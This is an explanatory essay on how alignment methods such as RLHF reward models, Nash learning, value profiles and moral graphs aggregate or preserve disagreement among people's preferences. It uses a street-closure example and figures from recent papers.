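In the street example, 88 of 100 residents mildly prefer full closure and 12 need exemptions. If each resident picks the plan with the higher utility for them, full closure gets 88% of the choices. With only two options, the fit reproduces this share exactly, so full closure's lead in fitted score is d, where 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.88 and therefore d = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 1.99.

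Mean utility gives the opposite order:

- full closure: 0.88 × 6 + 0.12 × 0 = 5.28
- closure with exemptions: 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 10 = 5.60

With full closure, the 88 residents gain 1 point each and the other 12 lose 10 points each, for a total gain of 88 points and a total loss of 120. The comparisons can't show this net loss because they record who prefers what but not how strongly. If the 12 lost only 5 points each, full closure would have the higher mean utility, but the residents' choices would be exactly the same. The break-even loss is about 7.3 points each, and the data don't show whether the actual loss is above or below that.

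Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data. If residents instead rated each plan with a number, an ordinary least-squares fit would give the averages, 5.28 and 5.60, provided that one resident's 6 means the same as another's.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes a less direct source of evidence, the time people take to choose. Its model assumes that people decide faster when one option is much better for them. It also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, so a resident who reads slowly and carefully could look as if she hardly cared.

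### How a losing option can change the winner

With more than two options, a single score can also contradict the majority. Suppose 60 people rank three designs for a square A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count, here its average win rate against the other two, is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its count is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. The fitted score therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

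Working out the fit shows what happens to the individual comparisons.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first option | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores match every option's total but are wrong for every pair. B leads because it easily beats C. If the council withdraws C, which nobody ranked first, only the 60–40 comparison between A and B remains, and A comes first. A council official who wanted B could therefore help it by adding a weaker design to the list.

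*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. But B is still a defensible choice here, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. If each step down a person's ranking lowers their utility by the same amount, B also has the highest average utility.

The Borda count in effect assumes such equal steps. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals how high people rank it on average. It therefore gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than average utility does. This hurts the 12 residents who can't manage without a car, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands. The researchers warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

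### How far below the best average can training fall?

People don't always pick the option they prefer, and how often they pick the other one gives some evidence of how strong their preference is. If each resident's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who prefers full closure by 1 point chooses it only 73% of the time, while someone who prefers exemptions by 10 points chooses them almost every time. Full closure's pooled share then falls from 88% to 64%. It still comes first, but its lead in the fitted score shrinks from 1.99 to 0.59.

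Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this evidence can help. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably people choose the better option. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

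(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. Suppose a person offered the best possible option and the worst picks the worst 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and the limit about 2.34, so the best guarantee any method can give is roughly 43% of the achievable average utility.

The loss comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which flattens as preferences get stronger. At this β, a preference worth 0.01 moves a person's choices about 1.15 percentage points away from 50–50. A preference worth 1 is 100 times as strong but moves them 49 points, only about 43 times as far.

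The proof constructs a population that exploits this gap. In one version, about 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and nothing from the rest. Everybody else gets 0.01 from each ordinary option and nothing from the special one. Comparisons between any two options then split 50–50, so no method can identify the special option from this data, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. Identifying it requires different data.

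Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit. It searches for a response, or a random mix of responses, that no alternative beats on average. Among the three designs for the square, it would pick A whether or not C was on the list. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one Bradley–Terry score and trains a model to raise it. RLHF has a worse guarantee. At the same β, its worst case is above 2.34 and no higher than about 5.5.

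Those figures apply when training can move the model anywhere. In practice, developers keep it close to the original model, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, annotators mostly see responses a and b compared with a third response, c, which the original model hardly ever produces, so the scores of a and b depend mainly on how each does against c. But the trained model can't produce c often either. It has to choose between a and b, and it may choose the one with far lower average utility. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting.

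These are worst cases over invented populations. In the street example, the distortion of choosing full closure is 5.60/5.28, or about 1.06, and Nash learning would choose full closure too. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the same model that developers then train, which is a more natural setup than their example. They call a good average necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't protect minorities.

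More data from each person would help. If someone repeated the same comparisons many times, how often they changed their answers would show how strongly they felt. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

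*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify how preferences vary across a population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, suppose half the residents of one street rank three plans A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while on a second street all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair of plans splits 50–50 on both streets, but one full ranking from each resident would tell the streets apart.

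### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 that keeps the pairwise data but has the model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. One version predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve, and another predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. Training makes it likely that a score drawn at random for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. The spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it needn't disappear as the data grow.

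They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. Hidden context accounts for the rest. The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone. When the researchers mixed the two without marking which criterion applied to each pair, r² fell to 0.53, a sign that the model lacked relevant context.

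In the original data, the user's request usually revealed which standard the annotators had applied. To make the conflict strong enough to test for, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The result shows that the method can detect two sharply opposed instructions, which is probably easier than detecting a subtle difference in values.

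The distributions also helped resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The ten-score version did so for 32% when the researchers ranked answers by its average score, but for 13% when they used the 1st percentile of each distribution, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

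A bell curve would describe the street badly. Full closure is worth 6 for 88 residents and 0 for the other 12, which gives a mean of 5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.95. A bell curve fitted to those values peaks at a score that nobody gave and puts just over 1% of the population below 1, when the actual share is 12%. Separate distributions for the two plans also wouldn't show that the residents who hate full closure are the ones who need the exemptions. Since training still uses only comparisons, the model can't learn how much those 12 people stand to lose.

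### Reward models with several peaks

Newer reward models can predict distributions of any shape. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from image generators. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the text of a response, until a score is left. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form two or more clusters. The main version learned from 569,000 examples with numerical ratings of up to 19 qualities, so, unlike a model trained on comparisons, it had direct evidence of how good people thought each response was.

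The researchers tested it on responses from HelpSteer2 that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. When the ratings were within one point of each other, 37.6% of the model's predictions had several peaks. The figure rose to 55.5% when the ratings were at least two points apart, and to 63.2% when a response had received both low and high ratings.

A prediction with several peaks is only a weak sign that raters disagree about that response. Raters were at least two points apart on about 43% of the responses, and on about 53% of those with a several-peaked prediction. The model predicted the overall distribution of helpfulness ratings better than a baseline that used the same distribution for every response, but the baseline did better on two of the three measures for correctness ratings.

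Wang and colleagues then average the 32 scores for ordinary training, which removes the peaks. The resulting chatbot scored somewhat higher on two standard tests than chatbots trained with two conventional reward models, but those tests don't measure whether minority views survived. The spread of scores was more useful for deciding when to abstain. On a benchmark of human preferences, setting aside the 30% of decisions with the most overlap between scores raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points. A council could use the same signal to choose which letters its staff should read themselves.

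A distribution of scores is easy to confuse with a margin of error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) also attaches a range to each score, but the range shows the precision of the estimate of a single reward, assumed to be shared by everyone. The model allows people to differ in how rationally they judge, but not in what they want. Someone who tends to prefer the lower-reward answer gets a negative rationality, which the paper interprets as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the data contained a feature that set the 12 residents apart, such as a disability, the model could treat their need for a car as negative rationality, and more data would only narrow the range without correcting the mistake.

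### Keeping every rating in training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, presented by Ali, Zhao and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested whether keeping disagreement in the data changes how a chatbot behaves. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which made 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different responses, and they gave different answers on the five-point scale in 85% of cases.

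The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to train seven language models. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers. The effects below are changes in toxicity from the untrained models, pooled across all seven, so a more negative number means a larger reduction.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
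|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but averaging the ratings into one number per response did about as well as keeping them all. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a signal that majority voting suppresses. The benefit may instead have come from preserving how toxic people found a response overall, which both the average and the full set of ratings convey. That would also explain why, in the same study, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for ratings simplified to yes or no.

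The training sets may also have differed in size. Keeping every rating can produce about three times as many labels as keeping one per response, and requiring full agreement would discard most of the responses. So the experiment gives a good reason not to use majority votes for toxicity ratings, but weaker evidence that keeping individual disagreements improves training.

A model can also become less toxic without respecting minority views. GPT-4o-mini alone judged the trained models, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. A model could do well by its standard while ignoring what some raters wanted. The choice of raters did matter, since models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035. But raters of the same gender often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ali and colleagues note that their sample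 covered only two countries and had too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities.

### Acceptable answers that lose

Choosing a single winning answer can hide agreement as well as disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so many people might accept either answer. If they had to choose one, the other would look wrong.

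In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged language model responses to prompts based on local online discussions about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged whether each response was acceptable. They could accept all of them or none. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three participants. Picking a single winner for any of these prompts would discard a response that a majority accepted.

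One response won on 57 prompts, another on 36 and the third on 14. Yet the three had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, so they were almost equally acceptable. Some of the gap in wins may come from how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of "acceptable", more than one response would have had majority support on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore can't show that the losing responses reflected distinct cultural views. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

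Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, which would score every response and so could score both independence dates highly. The loss would occur later, when training pushes the chatbot towards whichever answer scores slightly higher. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would at least record that the less preferred one was acceptable.

### When one score is good enough

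A single score is simple, and it lets developers learn from people who each answer only one or two questions. Chatbot Arena has fewer than three votes per user, so a separate score for each user would mostly reflect noise. Comparisons are also easy to answer, whereas numerical ratings would bring back the problem of whether two people's numbers mean the same thing.

The score also does little harm when people mostly agree. If everybody has the same favourite, that option beats every rival and comes first in the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score also puts the options in the same order as average utility if people's utilities differ from the average in the same random way for every option. Passing moods or careless reading could produce such differences, but the need for a car doesn't, because it raises the value of one plan and lowers that of the other for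 the same 12 people.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured how much groups lose when people with different tastes are all treated alike. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and checked six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise. When Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everyone, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 (lower is better). Giving each coffee equal probability resulted in only 1.12, because learning from the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Letting the mix depend on a person's groups reduced the figure to 1.08. They also prove that a group's loss approaches zero as its members come to share a favourite, if the method can learn which option that is and is free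 to serve it.

A fitted score, like the anonymous forced choices it comes from, doesn't show whether people agree. Full closure would lead by the same 1.99 if all 100 residents were alike and each chose it 88% of the time. Asking a sample of residents twice would help to show whether they agree, but only if the council stores each comparison with a code for the person who made it. The council would also have to ask residents how much the answer matters to them.

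## How can different people's values be recorded without averaging them?

Once the council stores each comparison with a code for the person who made it, it has to decide what else to keep about that person. It could record her demographic group, put her in a cluster with people who give similar answers, or write a short description of her values. It could also add her values to a graph that shows how people think one value relates to another.

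Suppose 30 of the street's 100 residents are over 65, and eight of the 12 who depend on car access are among them. If the council records only the majority view in each age group, both groups favour full closure and the record omits the 12 residents' need for access. If it records the spread of views in each group, it can see that 27% of the older residents need exemptions, compared with 6% of the younger ones. It still can't tell which older residents need them, and someone may wrongly assume that a 70-year-old who cycles everywhere relies on a car. Clustering people by their answers would group the 12 together regardless of age, as long as the council had asked a question that distinguished them from the other residents.

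| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group | Differences between groups | Who holds which view within a group |
| Cluster of similar answers | Common patterns, including ones that cut across demographics | Rare views, and differences within a cluster |
| Profile for each person | Who disagrees with whom, and a possible reason | Whatever the description leaves out |
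| Graph of values | The values people hold, the contexts they apply to, and which ones people consider wiser | How narrowly people agreed on a link, unless the votes stay on file |

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, argue for recording each person's values separately. Individual records can later be combined for any group, but a group's record can't be separated into its members' values. People also don't need to answer the same questions, whereas directly measuring the spread of views in a group requires many of its members to judge the same item.

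### From past judgments to a value profile

A value profile is a short description in words of one person's values. Sorensen and colleagues produce and use it in four steps:

1. They split one person's past ratings into two parts.
2. A language model, the encoder, reads the first part and writes down values that might explain it, such as "Discomfort with stereotyping".
3. A second model, the decoder, reads this description with a question from the other part and gives each possible answer a probability.
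4. Training adjusts the decoder to make people's real answers more probable. The researchers then test it on people whose ratings it has never seen.

They leave the encoder untrained, partly so that its descriptions stay readable. If a resident had answered 20 questions about streets, the encoder might write "puts quiet above convenience, but wants exceptions for disabled people". The decoder would then use that description to predict what she thinks of the electric buses.

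The researchers tried this on six datasets.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Morality of everyday situations | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| Prism | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
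| Habermas | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 |

The researchers treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a rater. This gave them 4,500 raters, which are probably more consistent than real people.

To compare a profile with other records, they looked at the probability that a decoder gives to a person's actual answers, with and without the record:

information in the record = average of log₂(probability with the record / probability without it)

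Suppose a decoder that has no information about a resident gives each of her real answers a probability of 50%. With her past ratings, it gives them 70%, a gain of 0.49 bits per answer. With only her profile, it gives them 64%, a gain of 0.36 bits, so the profile preserves about 73% of the usable information in her ratings. On the four larger datasets, the best encoder's profiles preserved more than 70%. These percentages cover only what the decoder could extract from the ratings, which may be a small part of what a person cares about.

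Demographic details usually added little. The profiles contained more usable information than demographic details in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was OpinionQA, where people's politics predict their answers to political questions very well. Giving the decoder both the profile and the demographic details generally worked best.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, found demographics even less useful when a chatbot gives advice. Their profiles came from a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values, completed by 959 Americans. They picked 152 of these people whose values differed as much as possible and had a small open model advise them on dilemmas in which two values conflict. Then they measured how closely the ranking of values in each response matched the person's own ranking, with 0 for no relationship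 and 1 for a perfect match.

| What the model received | Match |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| Only the values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 |
| Those values, plus extra training on them | 0.52 |

The system picks the relevant values by multiplying each value's importance to the person by its relevance to the dilemma and taking the top two. It also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the person. Using part of the profile worked better than using all of it, but the system still needs to store the whole profile because the relevant part depends on the dilemma.

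A language model scored these responses, and its scores may exaggerate the effect. When people rated responses from the fourth row, their scores for the emphasised values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The match was poorest for people who cared most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because the model leans towards caring and cautious advice by default. Even an accurate record of their values doesn't help them much if the system using it can't act on those values.

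### Predicting who will disagree about what

The decoders in the value profile study were well calibrated, so when a decoder gave an answer a 70% probability, people chose it about 70% of the time. This shows that the decoders allow for a realistic amount of difference between the answers of people with the same values. It doesn't show that the profiles describe people correctly, because Sorensen and colleagues saw similar calibration with the other records they tried.

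The researchers also tried to predict which items people would disagree about. For each item, they took 100 profiles that the encoder had written without using that item. The decoder predicted an answer from each profile, and the researchers used these predictions to calculate the chance that two simulated raters would agree. Items with higher predicted agreement tended to have higher real agreement in all three datasets that allowed the test, though the trend was statistically significant in only two. Predicted agreement explained less than 20% of the variation in real agreement. Most items had only about five real raters, so the measure of real agreement was very noisy.

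Even a rough prediction can suggest why people disagree. Suppose half the profiles result in a 90% chance of "hateful" for some comment and the other half in a 10% chance. Two random raters would agree half the time. They would also agree half the time if every profile resulted in a 50% chance, but then the profiles would not explain the disagreement. The study has a clear example of the first case, on whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The decoder gave "immoral" a 94% chance when the profile put the collective good first, and "moral" a 92% chance when the profile stressed individual liberty.

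This explanation may still be wrong about a particular person. Several sets of values can produce the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. For example, a resident who opposes every closure could be a libertarian, or a plumber who needs to drive a van to jobs.

### When a few clusters are enough

If most people follow one of a few patterns, the council may not need 100 separate profiles. Sorensen and colleagues start with 100 candidate profiles and search for a small set that works well for everybody, assigning each person to the profile that best predicts her past ratings. They are looking for latent types, which are groups that nobody has labelled but that show up in the answers.

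On DICES, two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information about raters, and on OpinionQA they preserved 51%. Eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles on both. One DICES cluster tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. When the researchers used four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly among them, so no demographic label could have replaced the clusters. The OpinionQA clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives. Clustering worked less well on hate speech and on ValuePrism, either because the search missed the best clusters or because the variation in those datasets doesn't fall into a few types.

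Somebody has to choose the number of clusters, and the choice can erase a minority. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. They judge a set of clusters by two numbers. Representativeness is the average share of comparisons on which people agree with their own cluster. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. Their method then looks for a low value of

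(1 − representativeness) / conciseness

Suppose the street has a cluster that favours quiet and one that favours convenience. The clusters disagree on 40% of comparisons, and residents disagree with their own cluster on 10%, so the ratio is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The council then adds a third cluster for the 12 residents who depend on cars. This cluster differs from the quiet cluster on only 5% of comparisons, nearly all about exemptions. Residents' average disagreement with their own cluster falls to 9%, but the ratio rises to 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, so the method would keep two clusters. The method counts how many comparisons separate two groups but doesn't measure how much those comparisons matter to them.

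### Values cards and the moral graph

All of these records start from answers to fixed questions, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, starts from a conversation. Their method, moral graph elicitation, produces a map of values meant to guide how a chatbot behaves. They tried it with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

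Each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive requests to ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent asked how to handle a 10-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and a third user asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the answer was a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about a time when the participant had lived by it, or about someone they admired, and what the participant or that person had paid attention to. It condensed the answers into a "values card", which the participant could correct.

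One participant began by writing that abortion is murder. Her interview led to this card:

| Religious Adherence | |
|---|---|
| Aim | Help users follow their religious beliefs |
| What to attend to | Situations in which those beliefs guide a decision |
| | Feelings of loyalty and blessing |
| | Actions that fit the beliefs |
| | What happens when a person doesn't follow them |

The participant accepted the card for Christians but said she couldn't encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot assured her that the card was personal to her and asked again. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card, so it records a general respect for religion that she had explicitly rejected.

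A program merges cards that seem to express the same value, and the trial ended with 85 distinct ones. To link them, GPT-4 writes short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure. If a majority says yes, the graph gains a link for that context. One link from the parenting case concerns motivation:

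Inspiring Discipline → Igniting Curiosity

In the reasoning behind the story, the person first wanted discipline because it leads to achievement and personal growth, then realised that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach both. Participants did not link curiosity to a healthy family environment, because neither clarifies or includes the other.

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values in a context. A value ranks highly if other highly ranked values link to it. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the graph can account for relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, though the evidence covers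 only one value in one scenario.

After the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value was in a fair position. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, since people can accept losing a fair vote without changing their minds. Participants also judged fairness from only those two neighbouring values, not the whole graph.

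### Does the graph preserve disagreement or rank it away?

Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging for two reasons. People often seem to disagree because they have different situations in mind, and an average doesn't record which value suits which situation. People also learn, and an average would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". By their definition, someone considers one value wiser than another in a context if she no longer needs the second there after learning to choose by the first. The first value either clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else.

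They also think that many conflicts disappear on closer inspection. A slogan may hide a value that the other side shares, two values may belong in different contexts, or a third value may balance them. When none of these resolves the conflict, they leave the link out, which happened about 4% of the time.

"Inspiring Discipline" stays in the graph even though curiosity ranks above it, and anyone can trace it back to the people who hold it. But wisdom is defined as a change within one person, while a link records what a majority thinks. The graph shows the same link whether 60% or 99% of people consider curiosity wiser. A parent who has thought hard about both and still prefers discipline looks like someone with more to learn, because the graph doesn't record her objection to the ranking. It also leaves out unresolved conflicts, so a missing link could mean that people were divided or that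 nobody compared the two values. The researchers found one small cycle in the graph, which they regard as a possible sign of an irreconcilable conflict, and ignored its links when they ranked the values.

The graph also shifts the subject of the disagreement from abortion to how ChatGPT should advise the girl. The leading value in the religious part of the abortion case, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is that ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. People who disagree completely about abortion could accept that as a way to advise her. This is useful for designing a chatbot, but it doesn't show that they agree about abortion.

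The stories may also create some of the agreement. GPT-4 writes each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot asks for the reasons behind a moral rating and then offers considerations that favor a chosen direction, without openly telling the person to change the rating. As the title indicates, the effects can last. That chatbot had instructions to persuade, so the comparison is extreme, but a story that presents only the case for moving to a new value isn't neutral either. Showing half the participants a story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline would reveal how much the writing affects agreement.

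Most of these problems are easy to fix. The formal definition of the graph already includes the individual users and their judgments. If the published version showed how many people answered yes, no and not sure for each link, readers could see a 60–40 split, and a system could leave two values unranked when the vote was close.

### Finding value statements in a pile of texts

If a council has a thousand letters and can't interview every writer, it can extract statements from some letters and check which others support or oppose them. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for this. A language model first lists three kinds of statement in each text. An observation presents something as a fact ("colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems"), an evaluation judges something ("hospitals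 in urban areas are corrupt"), and an agenda concerns what people should do ("mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns"). A second, smaller model then compares each statement with every text and labels the text as supporting it, contradicting it or neutral.

In interviews in India, researchers asked mothers why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum, the thick first milk after a birth, or might give cow's milk instead. Friedman and colleagues analysed 25 texts about each choice. The texts about choosing cow's milk supported the claims that colostrum is dirty and may cause fever or vomiting, while the texts about choosing colostrum contradicted them. Both sets supported the claims that mother's milk is healthy and that cow's milk is clean.

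The statements suggest that the two opposed groups share a goal, a healthy baby, and disagree about a fact, so a health service would do better to provide information than to look for a compromise. Separating observations from agendas helps to show this, while counting positions alone would show only the opposition.

The output also gives separate percentages for support and opposition. Unlike an average position, these distinguish a street where people disagree from one where they don't care, at least among those who write.

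In a blind test on only 32 paragraphs, two judges couldn't tell statements extracted by people from those extracted by the models. The labelling model scored 0.97 out of 1 on statements like those in the World Values Survey, but 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets, which are probably closer to how residents write. Friedman and colleagues also warn against assuming that a text's author holds the values extracted from it. In the colostrum interviews, for example, a mother who explained why some women avoid colostrum may well have fed it to her own baby.

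These labels don't indicate how strongly a text supports a value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) found that asking language models to score this directly gave unreliable results. On a scale from −10 to 10, models disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Results were steadier when a language model ranked several texts from most supportive to most opposed. *VALUEFLOW* converts these rankings to scores with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Plackett–Luce gives each text a weight. A text's probability of being ranked first is its share of the total weight, and each later place is filled the same way from the texts that remain.

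Ranking reduced the rate of opposite signs to 29%, which is still high for such a basic question. It also put pairs of texts in the order given by human labels 84% of the time, up from 77%. But Plackett–Luce gives each text a single strength, so it treats differences between readers as noise, much as a single reward score does with differences between annotators.

### What individual records cost

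Recording values by group risks stereotyping people, but it works with one answer per person, while a profile of an individual needs several. Sorensen and colleagues used only raters with at least four ratings, but most residents will write to the council just once.

Free text, such as a letter, contains more than a rating does, but the evidence that value profiles work for it is weak. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* includes one test on free text, using the reasons people wrote for their answers in the Habermas dataset. Examples of a person's earlier writing helped to predict the new text, but neither the profile nor demographics helped significantly. The examples may have helped because they showed a person's style, such as always opening with the same phrase. The dataset was the smallest of the paper's six, so a larger one might give a better result.

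Privacy is a more lasting problem. A person who rates 20 comments hasn't necessarily agreed to let anyone infer her moral outlook. On the street, a note that someone depends on a car may reveal a disability. Clusters expose less than individual profiles, although the members of a cluster of 12 on a street of 100 may be easy to identify. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write their own profiles in an interview, or correct the ones a system has inferred. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call value profiles sensitive personal data and say they should be used only with informed consent that a person can withdraw. They also warn that messages that fit a person's values are probably more persuasive to her. For example, a council that knows which residents value tradition could describe the same closure to them as a return to the street of their childhood. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest telling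 users when a system has tailored content in this way.

### Personal preferences and shared choices

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation is worth these drawbacks. Training on pooled preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers, 60% short ones and 60% informal ones, and these tastes are unrelated, a model that follows the majority each time suits only 22% of people in all three respects. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks that depend on knowing the user, and argues that people with unusual preferences can get better service without making it worse for anyone else.

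A personalised model can also reinforce what a user already thinks. If it learns that she distrusts the council, it may select and explain the news in ways that deepen her distrust. It may also suit her present values so well that she has no reason to reconsider them. Gârbacea takes both risks seriously but points out that a single model for everyone has the opposite effect. In research Gârbacea cites, extensive use of language models led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Proposed safeguards include showing users views they don't share and letting them see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

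Critics reply that people need shared standards. If every user has a different model, it is harder to audit the models or hold anyone accountable for what the models do. Gârbacea responds by proposing limits on personalisation. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, while value-laden subjects need safeguards. Factual accuracy and protections against harming other people must stay the same for everyone.

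That works for a chatbot's tone, since one resident can have short answers and her neighbour long ones, but they have to share the same street. Most of what residents write to a council about affects other people, and Gârbacea's rule requires a common standard for such matters without determining what it should be. Gârbacea would settle the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, so the case for personal preferences still depends on a method for making collective choices. People will also disagree about which matters are personal. For example, a neighbour may disagree with a resident who considers playing the drums at night a question of taste.

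## How can thousands of opinions be condensed without forcing a consensus?

A council that has recorded each resident's values still needs a summary short enough for its committee to read before a meeting. It could write a single statement that most residents would accept, such as "We want less traffic, and everyone must be able to reach their home." Or it could produce a slate, a small set of statements that together represent the residents' views. A slate of nine might contain eight statements in favour of closing the street, each with a different reason, and one from the people who can't manage without a car.

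People who have to sign a contract or a joint letter need a single statement. A committee that wants to know what residents think will usually learn more from a slate of statements, because a single statement that everyone accepts tends to leave out their disagreements.

### One statement for the whole group

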